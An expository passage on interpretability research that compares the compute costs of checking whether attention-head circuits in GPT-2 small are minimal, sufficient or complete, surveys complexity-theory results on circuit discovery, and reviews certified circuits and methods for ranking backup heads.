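Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. This seems to be a mistake. Without v₁, the other four components cancel and the output is always 0, and removing any of those four leaves its partner uncancelled. The circuit is therefore locally minimal, although it is five times the size of the smallest one. Only a circuit that includes v₆ shows the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality.

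At a tolerance of 0.5, the IOI circuit reaches only the weakest grade, quasi-minimality, assuming that the changes in the minimality table also apply to the main text's score of 3.10. Removing head 9.9 would make the circuit fail by lowering its score to about 2.74, which is 0.82 below F(M). The circuit is not locally minimal, because it would still pass without head 10.7, whose removal would raise the score to about 3.75, only 0.19 above F(M).

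Redundancy also counts against a circuit under all four grades. In the imaginary model with two identical sub-circuits joined by OR, the complete circuit still works when any one component is removed, so it is not even quasi-minimal. Searching for the smallest complete circuit instead of the smallest faithful one could reconcile completeness with the stricter grades, but each pass-or-fail check would then require a completeness test, which takes 134 million evaluations for 26 heads.

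### How many evaluations each grade takes

When the test concerns only faithfulness, checking a circuit takes one evaluation once the researcher has measured F(M). Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n evaluations, where n is the number of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the researcher lists the heads in some order and removes the first 72. If the remaining circuit passes, the next test removes the first 108, and if it fails, only the first 36. After at most eight tests, the search finds a circuit that passes but would fail if the next head on the list were also removed.

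The search identifies only one head that the circuit needs, and any number of the others may be unnecessary. For example, if removing the first head on the list breaks the model and removing more heads never repairs it, the search returns all 144 heads.

To find a locally minimal circuit, the researcher tests the heads one by one and discards each head whose removal leaves a circuit that still passes. The first pass takes 144 evaluations. A head that seemed essential early in a pass may become removable after others are discarded, so the researcher repeats the pass until no more heads can be removed. In the worst case, each pass discards only one head, and the total is 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 evaluations, or just under three hours at one second each.

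Checking a circuit that someone else has proposed involves different numbers.

| Grade | Finding a circuit among 144 heads | Checking a given circuit of 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At most 8 | 2, for someone who knows which head to remove |
| Locally minimal | At most 10,440 | 27 |
| Subset-minimal | Neither search guarantees it | 67,108,864 |
| Of smallest size | Neither search guarantees it | About 8 × 10²⁷ |

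The last two figures in the right-hand column apply when the circuit does belong to the grade and the researcher tries every alternative. The alternatives are the subsets of the 26 heads for subset-minimality, and all sets of up to 25 heads from anywhere in the model for smallest size. Evaluating one smaller circuit that passes would be enough to disprove either claim.

Hadad and colleagues prove that both searches can miss a subset-minimal circuit, using a network much like the one with the two constants. One component computes the right answer, and two others produce identical outputs that cancel because the network adds one and subtracts the other. Removing only one of the pair makes the answer wrong, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both. The binary search can also keep both if the order of the components separates them. The network can have any number of such pairs,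 so a locally minimal circuit can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest. With ten pairs, a search can return 21 hidden components when one would be enough.

### When adding a head spoils the circuit

These difficulties arise because a larger circuit can do worse than a smaller one. For example, component A passes the test by itself, fails with +1 added, and passes again with −1 added as well. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if every circuit that passes still passes after the researcher adds any other components.

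If the test is monotonic, a single pass through the heads finds a subset-minimal circuit, which takes 144 evaluations for GPT-2 small. Suppose the pass kept head v because the circuit failed without it, but the final circuit contains a smaller one that passes without v. Every head in that smaller circuit was still present when the researcher tested v. By monotonicity, the circuit should then have passed without v, but it failed, so no such smaller circuit exists.

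The reduction is even larger when checking a given circuit. If the circuit still passes after a group of heads is removed, it also passes when all but one of those heads are put back. Removing each head on its own is therefore enough to detect any superfluous group, which takes 27 evaluations instead of 67 million.

Monotonicity also helps find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal makes the full model fail. Every faithful circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set. Suppose A₁ and A₂ feed an OR gate B, and the model needs B's output. Then B is one blocking set, and A₁ and A₂ together are another. The smallest faithful circuit has one member from each, so it consists of B and either A₁ or A₂.

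Even a partial list of blocking sets limits how small a faithful circuit can be. Any such circuit must have at least as many components as the smallest collection that includes a member of every listed set. If that collection itself passes the test, it is a circuit of the smallest size. Testing every group of up to three heads in GPT-2 small would take at most 497,784 evaluations, or nearly six days at one second each. Finding the smallest collection can also be hard, but it requires no further runs of the model.

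Hadad and colleagues tried this on a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons and a test designed to be monotonic. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower bound on size, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass. The binary search was fastest but produced larger circuits, and the search for blocking sets was slowest.

The usual IOI test is not monotonic, because adding heads to a passing circuit can make it fail. At a tolerance of 0.2, the naive circuit passes with a gap of 0.1. The 26-head circuit contains all 13 of the naive circuit's heads but fails with a gap of 0.46. The full model contains both circuits and passes. The same pattern occurs at any tolerance from 0.1 up to 0.46.

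The negative name movers are a likely cause. In the minimality table, removing just one of them, head 10.7, raises the circuit's score from 2.62 to 3.27, which is closer to the model's 3.56. Accepting every circuit that scores at least F(M) − 0.2, with no upper limit, would not help. The naive circuit would pass whether its gap puts it above or below F(M), and the 26-head circuit would still fail with 3.10.

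A single pass over the heads of GPT-2 small therefore does not guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, though it may still find a good one. A researcher could repeat the pass with the heads in different orders, using 144 evaluations each time, to look for a smaller circuit. If none turns up, a smaller circuit could still exist that those orders did not reach.

Hadad and colleagues make their test monotonic by requiring a circuit to stay faithful for every value that the components outside it could take over a range of inputs. A component added to the circuit then takes a value that the test has already covered, so adding it cannot make a passing circuit fail. Under such a test, the naive IOI circuit would have to work even with the negative name movers at their normal outputs, so leaving them out would no longer help it pass.

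The guarantee requires that the inputs supplying the replacement values include the inputs used to test the circuit. Every mixture of component outputs from different inputs must also be one that some single input in the range could produce. This second condition is hard to meet because a later head's output depends on the earlier heads, so most mixtures may not correspond to any real sentence. A finite number of evaluations also cannot cover a continuous range of values, so Hadad and colleagues use formal verification, which takes much longer for each answer than one run of the model.

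## What complexity theory proves about the cost

A full completeness test requires 134 million evaluations if a researcher can learn about the model only by ablating heads and measuring the result. Even if the researcher has tested all but one of the 2²⁶ sets of heads and found no gap, the last set could still have a large one, because two models can produce the same scores on every tested set and differ on the last.

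However, researchers can also read the model's weights, and a clever procedure might use them to answer the question without trying every set. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, whatever the procedure. Researchers can use it to show that some questions about circuits have no fast general method, provided that a widely believed conjecture is true. They can't use it to predict how long a particular 26-head circuit will take to check.

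### Claims that a single example settles

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Testing every pair of n heads takes polynomial time, about n²/2 steps, but testing every subset takes exponential time because each extra head doubles the work.

Some problems have no known polynomial-time procedure but have answers that are easy to check. One example can confirm that something exists or refute a claim about every case, but confirming a claim about every case by examples requires checking every case. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness checkable in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The class P contains the problems that a procedure can solve in polynomial time without a witness.

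We can place the circuit tests in these classes by fixing a finite set of prompts, an ablation method and a tolerance for the difference between two scores, and letting the number of heads grow. Each evaluation then takes polynomial time, so a test's class depends on what a witness must contain.

| Question | What settles it quickly | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is this circuit sufficient? | Measuring F(C) and F(M) | P |
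| Is this circuit complete? | For "no", one set K with a large gap | coNP |
| Is this circuit minimal in the IOI paper's sense? | For "yes", one set K for each head | NP |
| Is this circuit subset-minimal? | For "no", a smaller circuit inside it that passes, or its own failure | coNP |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k heads? | For "yes", the circuit | NP |
| Is there a complete circuit of at most k heads? | No short witness known for either answer | Σ₂ᵖ |

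The sets that Wang and colleagues found with their greedy search are witnesses against completeness. Nobody has described an equally short proof that a circuit has no such set. Minimality also contains a "for every", since every head needs its own set K, but the circuit has only 26 heads, so a witness can list all 26 sets.

The last row combines both kinds of claim: there is a circuit such that, for every K, the gap is small. This is like asking whether a chess player has a move that wins against every reply. Naming the move doesn't prove the claim, because someone still has to check the replies, and finding one good reply doesn't disprove it, because another move might win. Problems of this form make up Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Its counterpart on that level, Π₂ᵖ, consists of problems that begin with "for every" and continue with "there is". NP and coNP are the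 first level.

Membership in a class gives only an upper limit on difficulty. Every problem in P also belongs to NP and coNP, so the table does not show that completeness is hard to test. Showing that requires a proof that the testing problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP or coNP, which makes it NP-hard or coNP-hard. A problem that is hard for a class and also belongs to it is called NP-complete or coNP-complete, but this sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time procedure solves any of these hard problems.

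### Finding circuits in a multilayer perceptron

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved such results for multilayer perceptrons, which are made only of the feed-forward layers that form one part of a transformer. A circuit is any subset of the neurons, and ablating a neuron removes it from the network. Two networks agree on an input if they give exactly the same output.

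| Query | Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Do some u or fewer neurons give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit ablation | Does removing some u or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Circuit clamping | Does fixing some u or fewer neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
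| Circuit patching | Can some k or fewer neurons, with their outputs from one input, impose that input's answer on others? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit | Do some k or fewer neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Circuit robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given part of the network? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |

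The first five questions are about finding a set of neurons. The sufficient-circuit problem, which limits the circuit's size, is NP-complete even for one input. Without that limit it would be trivial, since the whole network is always sufficient. Checking a circuit that has already been found takes little computation, because it only requires running the circuit and the network once each on that input.

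A necessary circuit is harder to check than a sufficient one, because the check must show that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of the proposed neurons. This definition differs from the simpler necessity test, which ablates the whole circuit and measures the model once. The model could fail after this ablation because of the particular neurons that remain, even if a smaller set of them forms a sufficient circuit.

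Robustness is the query closest to completeness, because both consider the removal of any subset of a chosen group of components. But robustness requires only that the network keep its original output, whereas completeness requires the network and the circuit to match after each removal, even if both outputs change. Adolfi and colleagues do not analyse that comparison, so their robustness result makes it plausible that completeness is coNP-hard but does not prove it.

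### How a party becomes a network

The proof for sufficient circuits works by translating a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Suppose someone wants to know whether a party includes ten guests who all know one another. This is an example of the clique problem, which is NP-complete. For any guest list, one can build a network with four layers:

1. An input neuron, which outputs 1.
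2. A neuron for each guest, which copies the input.
3. A neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, which outputs 1 only if both guests' neurons are active.
4. An output neuron, which outputs 1 only if at least 45 pair neurons are active.

Ten people form 45 pairs, so if fewer than 45 pairs of guests know each other, the answer is no. Otherwise, the full network outputs 1. A circuit of at most 57 neurons that also outputs 1 must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and at least 45 active pair neurons, which leaves room for at most ten guest neurons. Ten guests can activate 45 pair neurons only if they all know one another. The network therefore has a circuit of that size exactly when the party has ten guests who all know one another.

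A fast procedure for finding small sufficient circuits would thus also solve the clique problem quickly. Every other problem in NP can be translated into a clique problem, so the procedure would solve those quickly too.

The network has four layers however many guests there are, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, for sufficient circuits, the exponential part of the running time cannot depend only on the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit. The problem can therefore stay hard even when all of these are small. This result assumes a second widely believed conjecture. Limiting the network's width as well as its depth would help, but only because it limits the size of the whole network.

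An exhaustive search can be slow even when the circuit is small. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three attention heads and about 481 million sets of five. Trying every set is quick for the smallest circuits, but each additional head multiplies the work by a factor that depends on the size of the model.

Checking robustness, by contrast, takes computation that is exponential only in the size of the part under investigation. The same holds for checking whether a given circuit is complete, because every K is drawn from the circuit. A ten-head circuit takes 2,048 evaluations in a model of any size, although each evaluation takes longer in a larger model. Someone who wants a provably complete circuit therefore has a strong reason to look for a small one, or to group heads into fewer components.

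Accepting an approximate answer does not solve the problem either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time procedures that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and ones that can come within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic procedure: those that fail in only a small number of cases, those that are right with high probability, and those that are always right and usually fast. The percentage result does not rule out a procedure with a looser guarantee, such as finding a circuit at most three times the smallest size.

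The one-input version of the sufficient-circuit problem is NP-complete, so a researcher can translate it into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs for this often work well in practice, even though the worst case is bad. A researcher can also look for a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one component is essential, and finding one takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the success of ACDC, a search that removes one connection at a time. ACDC is fast, so it probably does not solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding this weaker kind of circuit.

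The complexity results show that counting all subset-minimal circuits is hard, but they leave open whether it is hard to find just one, of any size. This gap matters because many researchers would be satisfied with a circuit that has no superfluous parts, even if a smaller one existed.

### One input and all inputs

Adolfi and colleagues call a claim local if it concerns a finite set of known inputs and global if it concerns all possible inputs. The IOI tests take little compute because they are all local, so a researcher can run every prompt on the list. A network whose input is 100 binary digits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to run even for one circuit.

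To claim that a given circuit is globally sufficient is to claim that it agrees with the network on every input. A single input on which they disagree refutes the claim, so the problem of checking it is in coNP. Finding a small circuit of this kind means establishing that there is a circuit that agrees with the network for every input, and this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It can't be translated efficiently into a single satisfiability problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class.

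Completeness does not move up a level in the same way, because "for every K and every input" is still a single universal claim, which one set and one input can refute. The same reasoning applies to robustness. Adolfi and colleagues place its global version only in Π₂ᵖ, but a failing set and a failing input together form a short counterexample, so the problem is also in coNP. Since they prove it coNP-hard, it is coNP-complete.

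When both claims cover all inputs, checking a given circuit for sufficiency and checking it for completeness are both in coNP, so these classes no longer show sufficiency to be easier. This applies when each input is judged pass or fail. If the score is an average over all inputs, a single input can't disprove either claim, because other inputs can outweigh it.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a preprint on removing a system's inputs rather than its internal parts, shows how much the range of inputs can matter. It examines a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 distinct held-out images, but the classifier needs 15 to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, there is a pair of images that differ only in blocks the smaller set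 leaves out, yet receive different predictions.

The classifier is a decision tree, which divides all possible images into regions with one prediction each, so the audit could compare regions instead of checking 4.3 billion images one by one. Simas proves that without such structure, checking even a single deletion is coNP-complete when the system is a compact logical circuit. Choosing which inputs to keep within a budget is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if only some combinations of inputs can occur. As with circuits inside a network, checking one proposal involves a claim about every case, and choosing a proposal also requires a search.

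Adolfi and colleagues argue that the difference between local and global queries partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks faithful on one data set and fails on another. The IOI circuit fits this description, since it scored 259% of the model's logit difference on one type of prompt that repeats the right name. But agreement on one list of prompts wouldn't guarantee agreement on others even if searching for circuits were easy. The complexity result makes it unlikely that any efficient general method can find small circuits that avoid the problem.

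A global claim about a language model also doesn't have to cover every possible text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives more than 10⁷⁰ sequences of 15 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. The IOI family has 15 templates and 100 first names, so there are 148,500 ways to choose a template and two different names in order, before any variation in the place or the object. A researcher could run the circuit and the model on all of them and establish sufficiency for that whole family, but not for prompts built from other templates.

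### Certified circuits for image classifiers

The images near a given example form a continuous range, so no finite list can include them all. Hadad and colleagues handle this with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output obeys a given rule for every input in a given region. They define a region as all images within a small distance of some chosen examples. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every image in the region.

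Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, whereas this property compares two. The solution is a "siamese" encoding, which joins the two into a single network:

1. Copy the circuit and place the copy beside the full network.
2. Connect both to the same input.
3. In the copy, fix everything outside the circuit at constant values, such as zero.
4. Ask the verifier whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

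If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit has passed for infinitely many images at once.

A second version checks the circuit against all the replacement values that images in the region can produce, rather than one arbitrary choice. One half of the encoding runs the circuit on a fixed image x, while the other runs the full network on an image z that can be anywhere in the region. The values that the full network computes for components outside the circuit are fed into the circuit's half. The verifier must show that, for every z, the circuit's answer for x stays close to the full network's answer for x. A larger encoding can check both properties in one query.

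Hadad and colleagues used these checks inside a greedy search that tries to remove each component once. They tested it on four data sets of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (which detect local patterns) for the other three. For comparison, they ran the same search with an ordinary test on sampled inputs. The figures are averages over 100 batches, with one circuit per batch.

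| Data set | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only about one to three components larger than the sampled ones, but the search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. On every data set, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, although they had passed on the samples. A circuit fails if the difference exceeds δ at even one point in the region, so a failure may be slight and doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit assigns the image to a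 different class.

The experiments on replacement values gave similar results.

| Data set | Held throughout, zeros | Held throughout, averages | Size with zeros, averages and certification | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 s |

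The certified circuits for MNIST were smaller than the others, so stronger evidence of sufficiency does not always require a larger circuit. Neither zeros nor averages were consistently safer. These times are for finding a circuit, which takes one query for each component in turn. Checking a finished circuit takes a single query, but that query must cover a whole region, while the usual sufficiency test covers a list of prompts.

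To save computation, verifiers often calculate bounds on the output instead of its exact range. A certificate based on these bounds is still a proof, but if the bounds are too loose, the verifier may fail to certify a circuit that holds throughout the region. The search then keeps components it could have removed.

### Blocking sets and parallel routes

The same framework links finding small circuits to finding redundancy. Adolfi and colleagues use the term "necessary circuit" for a blocking set, which is a set that shares at least one member with every faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find the smallest faithful circuit. They also prove the reverse for monotonic tests, where the smallest set that includes a member of every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set.

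In the example where A₁ and A₂ feed an OR gate B, both of the smallest faithful circuits contain B, so B alone is the smallest blocking set. The other blocking set, A₁ and A₂ together, shows that the two senders can replace each other, which neither of the smallest circuits shows.

This suggests finding a complete circuit by listing every subset-minimal blocking set. Under a monotonic test, each component of any subset-minimal circuit belongs to at least one of these sets, so the full list would reveal every parallel route. In the OR example, the two blocking sets together make up the complete circuit.

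The search for blocking sets starts with single components and moves on to pairs, triples and so on, skipping any group that contains a blocking set already found. After each size, a solver computes the smallest collection of components that includes at least one member of every known blocking set, and the search stops if that collection passes the test. Computing this collection is itself an NP-complete problem, but existing solvers can often do it quickly.

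Redundancy makes this search slow. If a model has four separate routes that each suffice, a blocking set must contain at least one component from each, so no group of three components can block the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, extending the search from groups of three heads to groups of four would raise the maximum time from six days to nearly seven months. Even then, the guarantee would not apply to the usual IOI test, because that test is not monotonic.

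### What the results imply for language models

A hardness proof concerns the most difficult networks of a given kind. The party network was built specifically to contain a clique problem, and a trained network may contain nothing similar. Hardness also describes how the required computation grows as networks get larger, which doesn't determine whether 26 heads are too many.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on two grounds. First, researchers know little about which structures trained networks have, so it makes sense to ask what they can solve without assuming any. This seems right, since anyone who guarantees a procedure has to state the conditions under which the guarantee holds. Second, they argue that experiments already show the difficulty in practice, because existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

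The second argument is weaker because a search can fail when its designers choose a poor method, or appear to fail when the test is mismatched, as Miller and colleagues found with their compiled transformer. Poor results from current methods are consistent with the problem being hard in practice, but they do not prove that it is.

Trained networks could also have some structure that makes circuits easy to find. One candidate is redundancy, since a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit when there are many of them. Adolfi and colleagues think the available evidence is against such a structure, though they add that their results should not discourage attempts to interpret networks. Even if redundancy did make sufficient circuits easier to find, the parallel routes would make a complete circuit harder to establish.

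The proofs use multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and treat each neuron as a component. Transformers contain MLP layers, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results bear on searches for circuits of neurons in language models. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 attention heads, so the growth in computation matters much more when the components are neurons. The results apply less directly to the IOI circuit, which is a list of heads with every MLP left intact. The queries also require exact agreement, while circuit researchers accept a tolerance. Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work whether approximate agreement would make any of the problems easier.

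A more immediate limit on certification is that current verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments took up to an hour and a half per circuit on small image classifiers. Text is a further difficulty because a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and most points near that list correspond to no token. A guarantee for a small region around "Mary" would cover many inputs that no user could type, and it probably wouldn't cover "John".

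None of this proves that establishing completeness takes a lot of computation for a particular language model. The simpler argument about the untested set is firmer. A researcher who relies on ablation has to measure every set unless they know how the scores of different sets are related. Proving such a relationship can save an enormous amount of work, as monotonicity does in the search for superfluous heads.

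## Cheaper searches for missing components

A researcher who cannot test every set of heads has to guess where a missing component is most likely to be. The test that takes the least compute is to ablate the whole circuit and see whether the model can still do the task.

### Removing the whole circuit

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, call a circuit functionally complete if the model performs near chance without it. Testing this takes one new evaluation. They found that models often still did a task reasonably well without the circuit found by an earlier patching-based search, so those circuits had left out something important. Their own method looks for a circuit that can do the task while the rest of the model cannot.

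As with the naive IOI circuit, this test can miss a backup route that shares components with the circuit.

It is also unclear how close to chance is close enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the arbitrary cut-off with statistical tests, none of which requires a search through possible circuits. Their independence test asks whether the model's scores still vary in step with its normal scores after the circuit is gone:

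1. Run the intact model and record the logit difference on each prompt.
2. Ablate the circuit and record the logit difference on the same prompts.
3. Measure how strongly the two lists of scores are related. Shi and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones.
4. Shuffle one list many times and repeat step 3 each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a stronger relationship than the real order did.

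The test takes two evaluations, because shuffling the scores requires no further runs of the model. If the p-value is below 0.05, the researcher concludes that the rest of the model still carries information about the task. The IOI circuit fails the test, with a p-value of 0.01.

Shi and colleagues define a circuit by its connections, and their version of the IOI circuit has about 960. Removing the circuit cuts only those connections, so its heads can still pass information to each other through other connections. The failure therefore doesn't show that a head is missing from the list of 26. It may have the same cause as the drop to 22% when one of the circuit's discoverers kept only the listed connections.

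The independence test can also be wrong in either direction. If the model without the circuit still favoured the right name by exactly 3 on every prompt, it would do the task well, but the circuit would pass because a constant score is unrelated to any other score. Conversely, the remaining heads might be unable to choose the right name but still be influenced by how common each name is. If the intact model's scores also depended on that, the two sets of scores would be related and the circuit would fail. Reporting the average score after ablation alongside the p-value would distinguish these cases without extra model runs.

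A pass is also weak evidence when there are few prompts. A circuit for repeating text in a two-layer transformer passed with a p-value of 0.67, but that test used only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their test fails to detect a real relationship.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The independence test is one of three strict tests that Shi and colleagues propose. Another, the equivalence test, counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should score higher about half the time, and the researchers accept anything between 40% and 60%. The test takes two evaluations but ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit could pass by scoring far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest.

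Their third strict test is for finding superfluous connections. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this 10,000 times to measure how much removing an irrelevant connection typically changes the score. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not reliably change the score by more than that. With about 960 connections to check, the IOI test takes around 21,000 evaluations, or nearly six hours at one second each.

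Two easier tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the proposed circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits would. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the proposed circuit does more damage than removing a random one would, in at least 90% of cases. A circuit that falls short of 90% could easily beat 90 of the 100 by luck, so the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% significance level. Each test takes 102 evaluations: one for the intact model, one for the proposed circuit and 100 for the random ones.

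| Test | IOI circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Scores higher than the model on 24% of prompts | Fail |
| Independence | p = 0.01 | Fail |
| Minimality | About 20% of connections can go with little effect | Fail |
| Sufficiency | Beats random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections | Pass |
| Partial necessity | Its removal does more damage than that of random circuits of the same size | Pass |

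Two circuits that programmers had compiled into small transformers passed all three strict tests. The IOI results suggest that the circuit is much better than a random selection but is missing some components, which agrees with the evidence from the greedy search.

Partial necessity tests most directly for missing parts, but it is easy to pass. Random circuits contain few of the important connections, so removing the proposed circuit can do far more damage than removing a random one and still leave a working backup behind. For IOI, Shi and colleagues found that removing the circuit changed the model's behaviour more than replacing all of the model's connections did when the replacement outputs came from a sentence with different names, but not when they were zeros. One possible reason is that replacing everything makes the model behave as if it had read the other sentence, so it has little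 preference between the original names, whereas a partial replacement can push it towards the wrong one. Whatever the reason, heavy damage doesn't prove that the circuit contained every route.

### Comparing each head before and after a failure

All of these tests can reveal that something is missing without identifying it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a way to rank individual heads by how likely they are to be backups. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and then tests every other head u:

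1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate u alone and measure how much the output changes.
3. Restore u, ablate S and save the new logits.
4. Ablate u as well as S and measure how much the output changes from step 3.
5. Subtract the effect in step 2 from the effect in step 4.

The result is the head's score:

Score(u) = E(u, with S ablated) − E(u, with S intact)

Here E measures the size of the change from ablating u. It is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, not only the two names, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. Suppose the intact model gives two words a probability of one half each. If ablating a head lowers one word's logit by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, E is 1. If it lowers both by 2, E is 0, because the probabilities stay the same.

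A head that is equally important in both states scores 0, and a backup scores above 0. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers. Each needs one evaluation with S present and one with S ablated, and the two starting points bring the total to 284. With 48 prompts, the calculation took 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took six minutes.

The researchers prove that some backups cannot be found by testing heads one at a time in the intact model. Their example has a head b that is a backup and a head n that does nothing. The model's output depends on them as follows:

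Output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

The value of q is 1 when S is present and 0 otherwise, and w is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. Heads b and n each output 1, which ablation sets to 0.

| State of S | Change from ablating b | Change from ablating n |
|---|---|---|
| Present (q = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Ablated (q = 0) | w | 0 |

When S is present, the term (1 − q) cancels b's contribution, so making b slightly larger or smaller also changes nothing. The two heads therefore have the same output, the same ablation effect and the same gradient, and any score that uses only those measurements ranks them equally. After S is ablated, b supplies the whole answer and n still does nothing.

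The proof doesn't cover everything a researcher could learn from the intact model. A head's attention pattern can suggest what it would do if other heads failed. In GPT-2 small, the known backups attend to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads on average. Ranking heads by this attention alone finds the backups very well, but the researcher must already know that a backup name mover should attend to that name.

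### How well the ranking works

To test the method, the researchers checked where the eight published backups ranked. They scored the ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. With eight backups and 133 other heads, there are 1,064 pairs to compare.

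| Method | States compared | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head alone | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Simple gradient estimate | Both | 0.911 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

A score of 0.941 means that the method puts about 1,001 of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 708 for the best gradient method in the intact model. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Even a simple gradient estimate does well when the researcher computes it in both states and takes the difference. This requires only one forward and one backward pass per prompt in each state, instead of a separate run for every head, so it takes much less compute than 284 evaluations.

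Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups rank in the top eight, and six rank in the top 20. The other heads near the top could be mistakes or backups that Wang and colleagues excluded with their 2% threshold.

The test could be circular, because Wang and colleagues also found the backups by ablating the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses this with a second list, compiled without ablating the name movers. It contains five heads that attend to names and copy them but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five are published backups. The method scores 0.983 on this list, while ablating each head alone in the intact model scores 0.444. This makes it less likely that the original result merely reflects how Wang and colleagues chose their heads.

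The results also support the account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backups respond gradually rather than switching on suddenly. That paper's IOI experiment left one of the three name movers intact, whereas the researchers here weakened all three together in steps of a quarter. The average effect of ablating a published backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. But this is an average over the eight heads, so individual heads could still behave differently.

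### What the analyst has to know first

The method works only if the analyst supplies the right primary set. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. When each of the 16 best matches was used as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, worse than a random ranking. Using the S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.69, and using the induction heads gave 0.36. Adding one irrelevant head to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

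A scan of 284 evaluations therefore tests one suspected failure rather than searching for every set whose failure might reveal a backup. In a new circuit, the analyst must first find the heads that normally do the job and recognise that they do the same one. That may be the hardest part, and it is not included in the 284 evaluations.

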